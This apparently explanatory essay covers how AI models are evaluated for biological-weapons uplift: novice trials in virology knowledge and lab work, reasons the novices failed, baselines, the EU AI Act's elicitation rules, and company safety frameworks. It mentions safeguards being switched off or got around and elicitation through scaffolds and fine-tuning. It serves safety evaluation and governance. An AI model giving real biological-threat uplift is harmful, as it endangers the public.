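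The adjusted accuracy rose roughly 3.5-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. In the invented example, the rise from 30% to 45% is a gain of 15 points, a ratio of 1.5 and an odds ratio of 1.9. For rare catastrophes, the ratio often matters more than the gain in points. If 1% of attackers would succeed without a model and 2% with one, the uplift is one point, but twice as many attacks would succeed.

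On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices with models scored 27.7%, novices with only the internet 5.1%, and experts with the internet 22.2%. The comparison with experts may overstate how well the novices with models did, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The low score of the novices with only the internet is still hard to reconcile with the idea that anything online is already available to everyone.

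On one long design problem, the models made no clear difference. Novices scored 58.2% without them and 53.4% with them. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suggest that this left participants to read the right literature rather than find it. If so, finding the source is a large part of what models usually contribute. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this problem and some models refused to help.

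The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On a test of molecular biology, assisted novices scored 25.3% and the best model alone scored 49.2%. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard short questions, on which assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues think that people add most on open-ended problems. But a few participants had found the exact questions online, which is the human equivalent of contamination, so some of that advantage may not be real. The general pattern suggests that an uplift trial can understate how much a model could help, since users may get better at using models or let them work alone.

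Laboratory work is different because somebody has to carry out the advice by hand. In the largest public trial of this kind, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet with the leading models of mid-2025. The developers' safety filters were off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together modelled a virology procedure. They were given goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use.

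Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few successes, the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

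Other results in the trial suggest a modest benefit. People with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. On the task of growing cells, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they finished about six days sooner on average. They also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 recorded steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They decided on this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

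Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. During the trial, people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while people who had one became less convinced that it did.

### Why the laboratory novices failed

One explanation is that the novices lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from practice and is hard to put into words. If so, a better model might not have helped them much. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the conversations and laboratory notebooks and found that bad advice was also to blame.

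Participants could choose the right materials and method entirely on a computer, before any work at the bench. The original analysis counted 56 of the people with models as requesting the right materials, but many had requested several possibilities, only some of which were right. The notebooks showed that 33 people used the right materials in their last attempt, and 29 of these also used a suitable method. Twelve people succeeded.

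$$\frac{12}{56}\approx21\%\qquad\text{but}\qquad\frac{12}{29}\approx41\%.$$

Of the 44 people who seemed to have failed at the bench stage, 27 (about 61%) already had no chance of success when they reached it. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts, and they expect that a new trial could find more uplift. The 41% may overestimate how well the others would have done with good advice, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

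Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, also warn against relying on inexperience as a protection, arguing that some forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial doesn't contradict them, because it found that practical work was hard for novices using 2025 models but didn't measure how much of the difficulty would remain with better advice.

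It is also weak evidence about people with some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the effect of having a model, but they could check this only for growing cells, and nearly all their participants were beginners. A model that gives novices almost no uplift could therefore still be dangerous when a graduate student uses it.

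### What to compare a new model with

As more models become available, the internet alone is less obviously the right comparison. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial with 20 people, ten of whom used the company's new model, Beam, and ten an existing model, Kimi K3. The participants wrote plans for a hypothetical biological task, and graders checked each plan for 14 elements it would need to work. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

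Reflection wanted to know how much danger releasing Beam would add when Kimi K3 was already available. The company says its results were not statistically significant and included a significant outlier, but it also concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The comparison can't establish this because there was no group without a model, and two models that help a great deal would look as similar as two that don't help at all.

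A moving baseline also makes it easy to overlook a gradual increase. Suppose five models are released in turn, each raising users' chance of success by three percentage points over the last. Each company can correctly report that its own release adds little, but users' chance of success has risen by 15 points. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) avoids this for biological and chemical weapons by measuring a model's help against the tools available in 2021. A fixed baseline is better for judging the total danger, though a moving one is better for judging what a single company could prevent by holding back its model.

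### Model and system in law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 distinguishes models from systems much as Harding and Sharadin do. It treats a model as one component of an AI system, which also needs others, such as a user interface. The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, apply to systems. Companies that provide general-purpose models have separate duties. The strictest of these apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them and reduce the risks they pose across the Union.

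This gives responsibility to the company that trained the model, which makes sense because many different firms may build systems on top of it. But nobody can test what a model would do in the world without putting it in some system, so the company has to test systems to fulfil its legal duty concerning the model. The Act's 2025 Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, therefore includes rules on elicitation. Under the Code, testers should use state-of-the-art methods, such as scaffolds, tools, more computing per answer and further training. They should at least match the elicitation skills of people who might misuse the model, and the scaffolds and tools with which the provider expects others to use it.

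OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* closely follows the Code's list of risks. It sets out risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control.

### What the companies' own rules require

The companies' frameworks came before these laws. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they served as a foundation for the AI Act and for laws in California and New York. The frameworks differ in how they handle elicitation.

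OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, as AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out. The company plans to run automated tests often and more thorough investigations less often. If a test gives only a lower bound, a low score can't prove that a model is safe. OpenAI's decisions sometimes reflect this. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyber capabilities, though it had not shown that Astra was at that level.

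The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* says that testers try to equip a model with suitable scaffolds and other additions so that they also assess the systems people are likely to build with it. This is close to crediting the model and scaffold together, since the tests cover a range of future systems as well as the weights.

Version 2 of Anthropic's policy told testers to assume that attackers might get around a model's safeguards or steal its weights. Testers therefore had to test versions not trained to refuse, and consider what scaffolds, further training and expert prompting would add. The policy also linked each capability level to protections, and the original version committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling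 Policy* (2026), requires the company to publish risk reports and provides for external review of them. Reviewers will need to know how hard the testers tried, because a low score after an hour of prompting is much less reassuring than the same score after a month of further training.

To make this effort visible, Harding and Sharadin propose measuring how difficult an ability is to elicit by the amount of computing needed to bring it out through further training. An evaluator could then report how much training a model needed to reach a dangerous score, instead of giving a simple yes or no. This would be particularly useful for models with public weights, whose users can train them further. It would also describe the benefit of filtering the training data better than a single score does, because filtering mostly increases the training needed to restore an ability.

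Elicitation can also go too far. The experiments with scaffolds showed that a strong enough builder can write code that answers most of the questions without the weaker model. If biologists spend weeks putting their own expertise into a scaffold, a high score may reflect their abilities more than the model's. The Code's comparison with likely attackers is a sensible guide. A novice working alone couldn't build such a scaffold, but she could download one if somebody published it.

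Evaluators also have to decide how reliable a system must be before they call it dangerous. Someone trying to break into a computer can usually see at once whether an attempt worked, so a system that succeeds once in a hundred attempts may be dangerous. The novices in the laboratory had no such check on the advice they received, and many acted on bad advice. A single reliability threshold would be too strict for one kind of danger or too lax for the other.

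### Two ways to misread a result

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions about a dangerous subject. The answers to 60 of them are in its training data, and it gets 54 of those questions right and 12 of the other 40.

| | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the training data | 54 of 60 | 90% |
| Other questions | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Whole test | 66 of 100 | 66% |

An evaluator who treats the first group as contamination would report 30%. That is the right correction if she wants to know how well the model handles unfamiliar problems. As an estimate of danger, it could be far too low. If a share $w$ of what a user needs to know is like the first group, and the rest is like the second, the model will answer correctly

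$$90w+30(1-w)$$

per cent of the time. For someone following a well-documented method, $w$ might be 0.9, and the model would be right 84% of the time. For someone trying to invent a new threat, $w$ might be 0.1, and it would be right 36% of the time. Discounting recall would therefore lead the evaluator to miss the danger from people who copy known methods, who need the least skill to begin with. She might also miss a fairly simple remedy, since abilities that depend on particular documents are the ones that data filters remove best.

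The opposite mistake is to read 66% as a measure of general skill. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). Someone who read that result as general skill in virology might have expected o3 to guide a beginner through the laboratory tasks. But in the trial that summer, about 95% of the participants given leading models from OpenAI and two other companies failed to complete the central tasks. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) also discusses how far such test scores are from an estimate of real danger. A company that overestimates a model may block legitimate research, and people may stop listening to warnings if the harm doesn't follow.

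Uplift trials come closest to measuring what people can do, but *BioTIER* (2026), which tests whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, argues that such trials are too slow, expensive and ethically constrained to replace tests of the models themselves. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. By November, Rodriguez and colleagues had reported that newer models no longer made some of the mistakes that held the participants back. A trial can show how test scores relate to what people achieve, but evaluators have to keep testing new models to know whether the result still applies.
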